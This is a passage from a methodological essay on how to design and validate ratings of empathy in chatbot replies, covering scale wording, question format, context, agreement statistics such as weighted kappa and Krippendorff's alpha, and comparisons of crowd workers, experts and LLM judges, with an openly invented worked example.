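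Even with that correction, an average is a poor summary, because a good reply needn't do everything on the list. Suppose Tom rates the reply "No wonder. Packing her things means saying goodbye all over again." He gives it 5 for understanding, 4 each for emotion, concern and consolation, and the best score on both negative questions. The reply doesn't ask Dana a question or offer help, so he gives it 1 on each of those items, and the average is 3.6. A long reply that paraphrases, sympathises, asks a question and adds some advice would score higher, even if Dana found it exhausting.

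The six dialogue statements fit a scale of agreement, but the one about distress makes no sense for the many EmpatheticDialogues conversations about pride or excitement. "Fully understood" is also awkward. If Tom thinks the system understood most of Dana's situation, he could disagree because it missed some of it, or agree because it understood nearly all of it.

*Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) separates ratings of single responses from ratings of whole conversations more cleanly. Its FED dataset (short for fine-grained evaluation of dialog) covers 124 conversations: 40 with Google's chatbot Meena, 44 with the older chatbot Mitsuku, and 40 between two people. Five Mechanical Turk workers read each conversation. They first rated three responses on whether each was interesting, engaging, specific, relevant, correct, semantically appropriate,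 understandable and fluent. They then rated the whole conversation on ten qualities, most of which take several turns to show, such as consistency, variety and recovery from errors. At both levels, they also gave an overall score from 1 to 5.

Ratings of single responses and of whole conversations produced different rankings. Meena had the highest overall score for single responses with 4.19, followed by the humans with 3.85 and Mitsuku with 3.81. For whole conversations, the humans came first with 4.60, followed by Meena with 4.11 and Mitsuku with 3.10.

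FED has no question about empathy for single responses, and some of its wording is awkward. For example, workers had to answer "Is the response generic or specific to the conversation?" with no, somewhat or yes. They still agreed about as well on this question as on most of the others, presumably because the instructions explained each question in detail and gave examples. Awkward grammar may matter less than it seems if workers know what the researchers mean.

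### Agreeing with a statement or answering a question

It would be easy to reword Raamkumar and Loh's questions as statements, such as "The response shows concern for the person," but it is harder to decide whether workers should rate their agreement with statements at all.

*Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) describes the extra work involved in answering an agree/disagree question. To respond to "I am generally a happy person", someone has to understand the sentence, realise that it is about how often they are happy, decide how often that is, and translate the result into a degree of agreement. Errors arise in the last step. A person who is always happy might disagree because "generally" is too weak, and others might use "strongly" to show how sure they are rather than how happy.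 An *item-specific* question avoids this translation by asking how often the person is happy and offering answers from "never" to "constantly".

Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in the European Social Survey, which interviews representative samples of people. In one experiment, people in 14 countries said how often doctors discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it, choosing from five answers that ran from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always". About an hour later, one randomly chosen group agreed or disagreed that doctors "usually" discuss it, and another that they "rarely" do.

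The researchers then estimated the *quality* of each question, which is the share of the variation in the answers that comes from differences in people's opinions. They calculated it by multiplying two numbers. Reliability is the share of the variation that isn't random error, and validity is the share of the remainder that reflects the opinion and not a habit of using the scale in a certain way. For the question about treatment, this gave:

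- item-specific answers: 0.74 × 1.00 = 0.74
- agreement with "usually": 0.59 × 0.62 ≈ 0.37
- agreement with "rarely": 0.46 × 0.41 ≈ 0.19

The item-specific version was twice as good as the better of the two statements, and a question about whether doctors treat patients as equals gave a similar result. In another experiment, in which people described their jobs, item-specific answers had a quality of about 0.80, compared with about 0.60 for answers on a scale from "not at all true" to "very true".

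The one clear exception was the question of whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients. Its item-specific version scored only 0.21, worse than agreement with "usually" (0.48). Saris and colleagues think that most people don't know what their doctor is holding back, and that no choice of answers can make up for that.

Agreement scales also suffer from *acquiescence*, the tendency of some people to agree with any statement. Saris and colleagues report that more than a hundred studies have found it. People may agree out of politeness, out of deference to researchers who seem to believe the statement, or because agreeing takes less effort. The last reason is a particular worry with crowd workers, who earn more per hour if they spend less thought on each rating.

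Acquiescence makes systems look more alike than they are. Suppose one system deserves an average of 2 for empathy and another deserves 4, but a fifth of the workers always click "agree", which is a 4. The weaker system's average becomes

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4

The stronger system stays at 4, so the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.6.

These experiments asked people about doctors and jobs, mostly in face-to-face interviews, so the size of the effect may differ when people rate a stranger's message on a screen. The wider evidence is also less one-sided. Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Reconsideration of the Use of Agree-Disagree Questions*, recommend item-specific questions for most purposes, but warn that converting old questions is difficult. UWSC, the University of Wisconsin's survey centre, randomly assigned 64 people to agree-disagree or item-specific questions and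 interviewed them about how they reached their answers. Its study describes the evidence for item-specific questions as more mixed than one might expect.

Agreement scales can detect differences between dialogue systems. Kane, Giugno and colleagues (2022), in *A Flexible Schema-Guided Dialogue Management Framework*, tested SOPHIE, a simulated cancer patient with whom doctors can practise difficult conversations. Workers rated 308 responses from SOPHIE and 308 from a language model trained on transcripts of actors playing patients. They rated each response by marking their agreement with four statements on a scale from 1 to 5. SOPHIE scored higher on all four, by between 0.26 points (understanding) and 0.66 points (fluency), and all the differences were statistically significant.

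Still, item-specific answers are probably the better choice for a new task. They take the researcher an extra hour to write, but workers can pick an answer without translating their judgment into other terms.

### Five points, or some other number?

Many researchers would like a finer scale than five points. In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) tested four ways of rating the same material, with 40 Mechanical Turk workers for each. The workers rated the readability and coherence of replies from three chatbots in 50 conversations from Reddit.

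One group used a scale from 1 to 6. Two groups used *magnitude estimation*, in which the worker sees a reference reply with a score attached and scores the others in proportion, here from 0 to 999. The reference was the reply a person had actually written. Its score was always 100 for one group and came from a formula for the other. The fourth group ranked the replies from best to worst.

The table gives agreement as an intraclass correlation, where 0 means no agreement among the workers' scores and 1 means perfect agreement.

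| Method | Agreement on readability | Agreement on coherence | Correlation between the two qualities | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 33 |
| Scores relative to 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 42.8 |
| Scores relative to a calculated value | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 43 |
| Ranking | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 32.5 |

Santhanam and Shaikh conclude that continuous scores are more consistent than ratings on a six-point scale, but the fourth column suggests a less favorable explanation. Workers who used the six-point scale gave readability and coherence almost unrelated scores, while workers who used magnitude estimation gave them very similar ones. The second group may have chosen one number for each reply and entered it for both. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Anchoring would also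 raise agreement between workers, because they all start from the same number.

The six-point scale did poorly partly because some workers rated more harshly than others. On a second version of the measure, which ignores such differences, the scale reached 0.75 for readability and 0.83 for coherence, as good as ranking or slightly better. The 0.95 for readability is the only agreement figure in the table that missed the study's threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.001).

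Magnitude estimation would be difficult to use for empathy because it needs a reference reply that deserves a score of 100. A human reply in EmpatheticDialogues might be just "really?", which is too weak to serve as that reference.

Other evidence suggests that five points are probably enough. In the experiment about people's jobs, questions with four and eleven answer options gave data of almost the same quality. For agreement scales, Sociometric Research Foundation's *The Choice of Response Scales* found that more categories were no better than the usual five.

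Reducing the scale to two points is riskier. In FED, workers could only answer yes or no on whether a response was understandable and whether a conversation was consistent. These two questions had the lowest agreement, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.56, compared with 0.68 to 0.84 for the others. Mehri and Eskenazi attribute this to the lack of a middle option. But about 96% of the responses were rated understandable, and when nearly all ratings are the same, a few mistaken ones are enough to lower the correlation sharply.

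All the FED figures are also somewhat inflated. For each question, the researchers discarded the rating furthest from the average if its distance was more than half the standard deviation. With five ratings, the furthest one always exceeds that threshold unless all five are identical, so the rule removed the most divergent rating whenever there was any disagreement.

It is easier to write a distinct description for each point on a five-point scale than on a seven- or eleven-point scale. Describing every point has not been proven necessary. The eleven-point scale in the survey had labels only at its ends and worked as well as a four-point scale with labels throughout. But people know how secure their own job is, whereas a worker has no obvious standard for how empathetic a stranger's message is.

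Descriptions matter most at the top of the scale, because current systems score close together there. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, three models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy, and their margins of error all ran from roughly 4.0 to 4.3, so the ratings couldn't distinguish them. If 5 means "very empathic", an ordinary kind reply can earn it. A more demanding description of 5 lets raters score better replies higher than ordinary ones.

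### How much of the conversation to show

Reading a whole conversation takes time, so researchers often show raters only part of it or none. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, measured how this affects ratings. Mechanical Turk workers judged system responses from 40 conversations in which one person recommends films to another, rating each response's relevance (yes or no) and usefulness (on a three-point scale). Some workers saw none of the earlier conversation, some saw part and some saw all. Three workers judged each response in each condition.

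Workers rated more generously without context because they had no evidence that a recommendation was wrong. Agreement on relevance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.53 without context, 0.61 with part of it and 0.70 with all of it.

The pattern was different for usefulness, with 0.64, 0.68 and 0.56. Workers on that task also saw the user's next message, which could conflict with the earlier conversation when the full conversation was shown. For example, a system might suggest a film the user had already mentioned, and the user might then say they would watch it.

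Context mattered even though agreement was high. Workers in each condition agreed with one another on usefulness, but the labels given without context matched those given with full context only 15% of the time. Random picks from three options would match about a third of the time.

Siro and colleagues also tried giving workers a short substitute for the conversation. The first message in which the user stated a preference, found by searching for phrases such as "looking for", worked best. It raised agreement to 0.75 for relevance and 0.71 for usefulness, higher than with the full conversation. Summaries written by GPT-4 worked less well, and workers complained that they failed to convey the user's emotion.

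A study of film recommendations can't establish how to rate empathy, but that complaint matters more for Dana than for someone choosing a film. Showing only the first message wouldn't work for her either. It worked for film seekers because they tend to want the same thing throughout, but Dana's first message was about her landlord, and she mentioned her mother only in the second.

Kane and colleagues showed workers the previous two messages. As they acknowledge, this only tests whether a response suits what came just before it, and it did not measure how SOPHIE repeated some responses. For conversations as short as Dana's, the researcher should show everything up to the reply being rated, including the system's earlier messages. The researcher should hide Dana's next message, because her reaction would influence Tom's rating.

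### When a question doesn't apply

Some rating questions don't apply to every reply. Kane and colleagues asked whether the simulated patient "expresses appropriate emotions", which raters can't judge from a reply such as "I'm taking Lortab for the pain." They added a "not applicable" option to that question and to the one about whether the response suited a cancer patient, and left "not applicable" answers out of the averages.

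Without a "not applicable" option, workers have to rate replies that the question doesn't fit, and many will choose 3. The average then mixes those replies with mediocre ones. But a lazy worker can use "not applicable" to avoid thinking, so Mehri and Eskenazi required a written reason for it, which makes it the slowest answer to give.

An "I don't know" option also has to mean only one thing. In *Evaluation of Response Generation Models*, Mousavi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2022) published a detailed procedure for rating single responses and tried it on Italian conversations about personal events and emotions. For each of four qualities, workers could choose a positive answer, a negative one or "I don't know", which was meant to avoid forcing a judgement from people who couldn't make one. But for appropriateness, they defined "I don't know" as meaning that some parts of the response made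 sense in the conversation and others didn't. That is a definite judgement, equivalent to a middle score, so the researchers couldn't distinguish workers who were unsure from those who thought the response was partly appropriate.

### One reply and one question at a time

Mousavi and colleagues showed workers one reply at a time, because workers who see several together tend to pick the best instead of judging each one. Workers rated all the replies to a conversation on one quality before moving on to the next quality. The conversation stayed on the left of the screen so they didn't have to reread it. Rating in this order also separates a worker's empathy and fluency scores for the same reply, which might weaken the halo effect, though the study didn't test that.

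In *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (2024), people on Prolific read a post from someone seeking support and rated six replies to it, one per page, with the post repeated on each page. The same people rated every system on the same posts, so differences in scores can't come from some systems getting easier posts or more lenient raters, as they could in the 2019 study by Rashkin and colleagues. The researchers deliberately included some replies low in empathy, and found that these broke up the monotony and kept people from giving every reply the same score.

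Workers compare each reply with the ones they have already seen, so a mediocre reply looks kind after a cold one. If the same system always follows the cold reply, its ratings will be inflated, so the order should be random for each worker. Kane and colleagues randomised in a similar way. Their workers always rated "Patient A" and then "Patient B", but the systems were randomly assigned to those labels.

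There is less evidence about the order of the questions. Research cited by Saris and colleagues suggests that people need at least 20 minutes to forget their answer to a related question, but a worker on a rating task has only a few seconds between questions. Each answer therefore probably influences the next, so the most important question should come first. For an empathetic system, that is the question about feelings, and fluency should come last. Kane and colleagues also told workers to overlook fluency when they answered the other questions, which adds only one sentence to the instructions.

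Raters do worse with each extra question. Finch and colleagues found that their raters couldn't keep track of up to nine behaviour labels at once. Four to six questions per reply is a reasonable limit.

### Examples, reasons and a trial run

How much raters agree on empathy depends a lot on the questions they are asked. Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy* describes research in which agreement, even among experts, varied widely across four sets of questions. Researchers can test the wording cheaply before the main study.

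Mousavi and colleagues ran two pilots on five conversations, with three experts and three non-experts from their institution, and changed the guidelines and the screen after each. They then gave crowd workers the same five conversations as a paid test. Of the 40 who took it, 35 agreed well enough with the pilot group to go on to the main task.

The researchers also used the pilot to set the pay, but it underestimated how long crowd workers would need. The non-experts had taken 15 minutes for five conversations, so the researchers allowed 35 minutes for a batch of about ten and paid £4.67, or £8 an hour. The crowd workers took 45 minutes on average, so they earned about £6.20 an hour, only just above Prolific's minimum. A pilot with a few Prolific workers would have given a better estimate.

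Workers also had to give a reason for certain answers, mostly negative ones, by ticking one or writing their own. When the researchers gave a model extra information about the person's story, workers rejected fewer of its responses as generic but more for contradicting the conversation, in almost the same proportion. Without the reasons, the totals would have suggested that the extra information made little difference.

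### A model task

The following task is an illustration. Nobody has tested it, and the ratings at the end are invented. It applies the choices above to Dana's conversation, which is on the left of the screen, with the system's latest reply in a box. The instructions read:

> Please read the whole conversation, then rate only the reply in the box, taking into account everything that came before it. Answer each question separately, because a reply can do well on one and badly on another. Ignore spelling and grammar until question 5. Judge only the words; you don't need to decide whether a program can have feelings. As an example for question 1, suppose someone writes that they have failed their driving test for the third time. "I'm sorry to hear that" gets a 2, because it would suit many other messages. "That's disappointing" gets a 3. "Three times! You must dread the sight of that test centre"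 gets a 5.

The example is about a driving test so that it doesn't give away the answers for Dana. The five questions appear one after another, each with its own answers:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How well does the reply capture Dana's feelings? | It ignores them or gets them wrong | It uses a stock phrase that would suit many other messages | It names the right feeling but gives no reason for it | It connects the right feeling with something she has said | It also puts into words something she only hinted at |
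| 2. How cold or warm is the tone? | Very cold | Fairly cold | Neither cold nor warm | Fairly warm | Very warm |
| 3. How closely does the reply follow from Dana's last message? | Not at all | It picks up a word or a side issue | It picks up part of her main point | It responds to her main point | It responds to her main point and uses something she said earlier |
| 4. How useful would the advice be to Dana right now? | Harmful | Useless | Slightly useful | Fairly useful | Very useful |
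| 5. How easy is the reply to read? | Impossible to understand | Difficult | Takes some effort | Fairly easy | Very easy |

Question 4 has a sixth option, "The reply gives no advice". If Tom chooses a 1 or 2 on any question, a box appears where he copies the words that led him to that rating.

The task omits Raamkumar and Loh's questions about selflessness and mirroring because a worker can't see them in a text. It also omits their questions about judgement and concern, because judgemental replies and replies that show no concern will lose points for tone. It omits exploration because a good reply doesn't always include a question, though a researcher who cares about follow-up questions could count them without raters. Question 5 covers only how easy the reply is to understand, not its grammar, so that it has one meaning.

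Tom rates two replies to Dana, in random order and on separate pages:

| Question | "No wonder. Packing her things means saying goodbye all over again." | "I'm sorry to hear that. Moving companies can often do the packing for you." |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feelings | 5 | 2 |
| 2. Tone | 4 | 3 |
| 3. Connection | 5 | 2 |
| 4. Advice | The reply gives no advice | 2 |
| 5. Reading | 5 | 5 |

The first reply gets a 5 for feelings because it describes packing as being like Dana losing her mother again, which she hinted at in her story about the door but never said. It gets a 5 for connection because it explains why she closes the door and draws on what she said earlier about her mother's death. Tom gives it a 4 for tone because he finds it a little short to be very warm.

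Tom gives the second reply a 2 on question 1 because the apology is a stock phrase and the rest has nothing to do with Dana's feelings. He gives it a 2 for connection because it addresses the packing but not the reason she hasn't done it. He thinks the advice is useless to Dana at this moment, though it would be sensible for someone short of time, and he copies "Moving companies can often do the packing for you." into the box.

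Priya, who gave the same reply a 4 for empathy on the old scale because it was polite and practical, might still disagree with him and choose a 4 for both tone and advice. But the description of a 2 on the first question fits "I'm sorry to hear that" so closely that she would find it hard to choose anything higher. The researcher would see her liking for practical help in her advice rating.

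## Do crowd workers agree with each other and with trained experts?

Better wording should bring Tom's and Priya's scores closer together, but researchers still have to measure how close they are. To do this, researchers compare the disagreement they find with the disagreement that chance would produce, because two raters can give the same score without reading the replies. Two people who click at random on a five-point scale will match a fifth of the time, and two people who give almost everything a 5 will nearly always match.

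### Kappa and alpha

For five-point scales, a common choice is *quadratically weighted kappa*, a version of Cohen's kappa that takes account of how far apart two scores are. It squares each gap, so a 2 against a 4 counts four times as much as a 3 against a 4. The formula is

κ = 1 − O / E

O is the average squared gap between two raters' scores for the same reply. E is the average squared gap when every score from one rater is paired with every score from the other, regardless of which reply each score was for. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

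Suppose Tom and Priya both rate the moving-company reply and four others (the scores are invented):

| Reply | Tom, empathy | Priya, empathy | Squared gap | Tom, fluency | Priya, fluency | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving companies | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.4 |

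For empathy, the observed disagreement O is 1.0. Pairing each of Tom's five scores with each of Priya's gives 25 pairs with an average squared gap of 3.4, which is the disagreement expected by chance, so κ = 1 − 1.0/3.4 ≈ 0.71.

*Krippendorff's alpha* has the same form, but it works for any number of raters and allows missing scores. It calculates E differently, by pooling everyone's scores and averaging the squared gap over all pairs in the pool. For Tom and Priya, E is 3.58 and alpha is 0.72.

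Kappa and alpha are usually close, but they differ when raters use different parts of the scale. Suppose Ben gives all five replies a 4 and a stricter worker gives them all a 2. The average squared gap is 4, and shuffling the ratings among the replies doesn't change it, so kappa is 0. Alpha instead draws pairs from the pool of all ten ratings. Many of these pairs are two 4s or two 2s, which have no gap, so E falls to 2.22 and alpha is 1 − 4/2.22 = −0.8. One rater being much stricter than another can therefore be enough to make alpha negative.

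### When nearly every score is a 5

For fluency, Tom and Priya look at least as consistent as they did for empathy. They match on three replies out of five and are never more than a point apart. But O is 0.4 and E is only 0.32, so

κ = 1 − 0.4/0.32 = −0.25

Their agreement is apparently worse than chance. When almost all the scores are 5s, randomly paired scores also hardly differ, so two small disagreements are enough to push kappa below zero.

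Kappa measures whether raters tell replies apart in the same way, so it can be low when the replies are all fluent and there is little to tell apart. Careless raters can also produce a low kappa, so the figure is hard to interpret unless researchers also publish the spread of the scores and the share of exact matches.

Weighted kappa is also unstable for behaviours that rarely occur. Partly for this reason, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, asked raters whether a behaviour was present before asking how strong it was.

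### Three experts, a crowd and three language models

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test so far of whether crowd workers judge empathy as experts do. It began as a preprint, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* has since published it, according to Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026).

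The researchers took 50 conversations from each of four collections. In all 200, a person tries to support someone with a problem, so the study tested judgements of human replies and not of a dialogue system's. Each collection came with its own questions:

- EmpatheticDialogues: the three from 2019, on a scale from 1 to 5. The sample covered only negative emotions such as sadness, fear and shame.
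- EPITOME, a set of Reddit posts and replies: three questions on a three-point scale, about warmth, exploring the person's feelings and showing understanding.
- Perceived Empathy: nine questions on a seven-point scale, such as how "seen" or "cared for" the reply would make the person feel.
- Lend an Ear, a new set about trouble at work: six questions on a five-point scale, including some about faults such as dismissing the person's emotions.

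Three experts in communication, all co-authors of the paper, gave 3,150 ratings by answering all 21 questions. Two were senior professors, and the third was a junior researcher who had trained with one of them, so part of their agreement may come from shared teaching. The experts had only a brief introduction to the questions. The crowd contributed 2,844 ratings, most of them from the earlier studies that had created the collections.

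Three language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated the same conversations. All three are now out of date. Their results were similar, so the main comparison uses Gemini.

Kumar and colleagues used the experts' agreement with each other as the benchmark, rather than the traditional labels, which call a kappa above 0.60 "substantial". The median kappa was 0.58 between two experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts' median score, and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. The preprint's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but the 21 values in the results have a median of 0.33, so 0.20 looks like a mistake, though both figures are well below Gemini's.

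### The three questions from 2019

The average kappa between experts was 0.41 for the EmpatheticDialogues questions, the lowest of the four sets. It was 0.46 for EPITOME, 0.55 for Lend an Ear and 0.60 for Perceived Empathy. The details for the three questions are less tidy:

| Question | Pairs of experts | Experts and crowd | Experts and Gemini | Crowd and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.51, 0.53, 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
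| Relevance | 0.44, 0.49, 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Fluency | 0.11, 0.28, 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Fluency lowers the experts' average. The other six values average about 0.53, close to the result in Lend an Ear. People wrote these replies, and most were probably easy to read, so the experts may have had the same problem as Tom and Priya.

For empathy, the experts agreed fairly well with one another but hardly at all with the crowd. For relevance and fluency, the crowd agreed with the experts more than Gemini did. Kumar and colleagues conclude that language models are more reliable than crowd workers across all four sets of questions. That holds for 18 of the 21 questions, but on the other three, which date from 2019, the crowd's average kappa with the experts was higher than Gemini's (0.35 versus 0.28).

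This is harder to judge because the supplement to the preprint gives different figures for Gemini with the same style of prompt: 0.45 for empathy, 0.45 for relevance and 0.44 for fluency. By those figures, Gemini beats the crowd on average. For relevance, however, all six combinations of model and prompt in the supplement (0.22 to 0.53) are below the crowd's 0.56. With only 50 conversations, a kappa can easily be off by 0.2 in either direction, so none of these rankings is reliable.

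A bigger problem with the 0.15 for empathy is that it may not measure how well someone like Tom, who reads the conversation afterwards, agrees with an expert. Kumar and colleagues didn't collect new crowd scores for these conversations but used two that came with the dataset. These fit the "selfeval" column, whose scores probably came from the two people in the conversation. If so, one of the "crowd workers" may have been the Listener whose empathy was being rated.

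The experts' scores on the three questions also overlapped. The researchers measured this with the *variance inflation factor*:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

The variance inflation factor is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in one question's scores that the other questions can predict. The factor is 1 if the other questions predict none of the variation and 10 if they predict 90% of it, which is a conventional sign of serious overlap. The factor exceeded 10 for all three questions and for eight of the nine in Perceived Empathy.

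Taken literally, the factor implies that an expert's empathy and relevance scores predict more than 90% of the variation in that expert's fluency scores. This is hard to believe when the experts agreed so little about fluency. One possible explanation is that the calculation leaves out the constant term, which makes the factor high whenever scores lie far from zero, even for unrelated questions. The code is public, so other researchers can check this. Some overlap between the questions is likely anyway, because their three averages moved closely together in the 2019 study.

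### Generous scores

Crowd workers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues call this empathy inflation and suggest that they give credit for good intentions, while experts judge the words.

One conversation from Lend an Ear contains the reply "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered it dismissive because it treats a person's trouble as something everybody has. Of four crowd workers, one also found it dismissive, one thought it validated the person's emotions, one thought it encouraged them to say more, and one thought it showed understanding.

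Such misreadings seem to have been common. In 48% of the conversations that the experts judged dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding, whereas no two experts ever disagreed in this way. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because some conversations had up to 11 crowd workers, and each additional worker makes it more likely that at least one will see validation or understanding. For EPITOME, where each conversation had a single worker with up to an hour of training, crowd workers found strong signs of understanding in 50% of conversations, while experts found them in 20%.

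Generous scoring by the crowd lowers kappa even when the crowd and the experts put replies in the same order. Suppose the experts give four replies 2, 3, 2 and 3, and the crowd gives them 3, 4, 3 and 4. The crowd has added a point to each score, so the correlation is 1. But O is 1 and E is 1.5, so kappa is only 0.33, the same as the crowd's median in the study. A researcher could use either set of scores to find out which of two systems is better, but the crowd's scores would mislead one who wants to report that a system "scores 4 for empathy".

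Studies that report kappa for ratings should also report a plain correlation, which is unaffected when one rater is consistently stricter than another. If the correlation is high but kappa is low, the raters differ mostly in how high they score, and if both are low, they disagree about which replies are better.

### Agreeing with each other about something else

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalyzed a well-known set of ratings of 1,600 news article summaries. Three experts and five crowd workers had scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The experts' and the crowd's average scores were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07.

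The crowd workers agreed with each other, but apparently not about the quality of the summaries. One worker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, and the reliability of their average was 0.83, slightly higher than the experts' 0.79 on coherence. Sixteen systems had each summarised the same 100 articles. Differences between systems explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores but about 1% in the crowd's, no more than chance would give. The crowd's scores depended much more on the article than on the system.

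If a whole panel made Priya's mistake of rating politeness instead of empathy, the results would look like this. The study doesn't show what the crowd was responding to, and the two panels followed different procedures, since the experts saw one another's scores before a second round. The study also used news summaries, which are very different from the example of Dana's bedroom door.

Recent evidence on emotional support is less bleak. Chi and colleagues had 94 Prolific workers rate GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts. Two people from a counselling programme and two newer language models rated 60 of the same replies. The raters looked for soothing, reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the person's version of events). For example, "Your landlord must have planned this to hurt you" would endorse a suspicion that Dana might be better off without.

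| Who is compared | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert with the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with the experts' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max with the experts' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Lay raters' average with the experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| One lay rater with another | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

The last row is an intraclass correlation and the others are weighted kappas, so they can be compared only roughly. Single lay raters agreed poorly with one another, but the average of about three lay raters agreed moderately with the experts. This agreement with experts is much better than in the news study, and it suggests that crowds can notice some of what experts notice if the questions describe specific behaviours.

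Lay raters missed 12 of the 30 cases of endorsement that both experts had marked. But when both experts agreed that a soothing behaviour was absent, the lay majority said it was present 41% of the time.

*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), a later study by much of the Northwestern team, is more favourable to the crowd. It found that ordinary participants reliably recognise replies that follow the experts' criteria as more expressive of empathy. Ordinary people may be able to tell a good reply from a poor one but still be bad at rating how good each one is.

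### Are the experts the right standard?

All these comparisons treat expert ratings as the standard, but experts often disagree among themselves. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 language-model replies to invented messages about mental illness. The psychiatrists had detailed descriptions for every point of a five-point scale and a 90-minute session to practise together. For empathy, their intraclass correlation was 0.20 and Krippendorff's alpha was −0.02. For relevance, the figures were 0.26 and 0.06. Krippendorff's usual minimum alpha for drawing conclusions is 0.67.

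The psychiatrists used the scale very differently. On empathy, the most lenient scored 1.24 points higher on average than the strictest. On whether a reply made the limits of an AI system clear, alpha was −0.20. A difference in strictness explains this better than Jafari and colleagues' interpretation that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 on that question, because hardly any reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. When a colleague gave a reply a 4, the strict psychiatrist gave it a 2 in 96% of cases, barely more often than the overall 92%.

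In interviews, each of the three raters described a consistent approach. One looked mainly for harm, another considered whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third paid most attention to culture and context. They disagreed because they used different criteria, not because they were careless, so an average of their scores doesn't represent any one rater's view.

Experts may find it harder to agree in psychiatry, and the replies all came from language models of similar quality, which lowers agreement for the same reason as in the fluency example. But expert agreement was also low in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), where 8 to 10 experts rated each transcript of simulated counselling in Japanese and the reliability of a single expert's empathy rating was between 0.20 and 0.26. The Northwestern study is the exception here, with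 agreement of 0.51 to 0.62 among its three experts, who had much in common.

For six of the nine Perceived Empathy questions, Kumar and colleagues could also compare crowd and expert scores with those of the people who had shared their problems. The crowd agreed with these people more than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. The crowd therefore seems better at predicting whether a reply makes someone feel understood.

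The researchers suspect that the two groups' ratings are artificially close because both groups may be generous. The support-seekers mostly chose 5, 6 or 7 out of 7. The worry is reasonable, since kappa falls when one group is stricter, as the experts were. The experts could have ranked the replies in the same order as the support-seekers and still got a kappa near 0.11. A plain correlation would show whether they did.

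If strictness explains the experts' low kappa with support-seekers, it may also explain part of the crowd's low kappa with the experts, which the study presents as a failure of the crowd. And 0.33 is a weak result for a stand-in. Whether the judge needs to have been part of the conversation is a separate question.

An expert and a support-seeker can disagree about a reply's empathy and both be right, because they are judging different things. Dana might feel very well understood by a reply that agrees her landlord is out to get her, while an expert would mark the reply down for agreeing. It is more useful to decide, before collecting any ratings, whether the study is about how replies feel or what they do than to ask which of the two is the true judge of empathy.

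### Can a language model replace the crowd?

The case for LLM judges is fairly good for questions about what replies do. Across the 21 questions in the Northwestern study, Gemini tended to agree more with the experts where the experts agreed more with one another (a correlation of 0.67). The same correlation for crowd workers was only 0.17. Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight that LLM judges "are only as reliable as the framework is".

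Part of the models' advantage came from their prompt, which contained a long guide to empathic communication and three example conversations scored by the experts. Most crowd workers had no similar guidance. People who had just read the same guide and examples might also have come closer to the experts, though an hour's training wasn't enough to close the gap for the EPITOME workers. On whether a reply explored the person's feelings, the EPITOME workers' kappa with the experts was 0.51, compared with 0.74 to 0.84 between pairs of experts and 0.76 for Gemini.

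The models did much worse than the experts at identifying replies that dismiss emotions. Pairs of experts had kappas of 0.35 to 0.51, while Gemini had 0.17 and no model and prompt combination in the supplement exceeded 0.14. These figures are uncertain because the fault is rare, but a judge that overlooks "we all wish things were different" would miss what a person in Dana's position would probably mind most.

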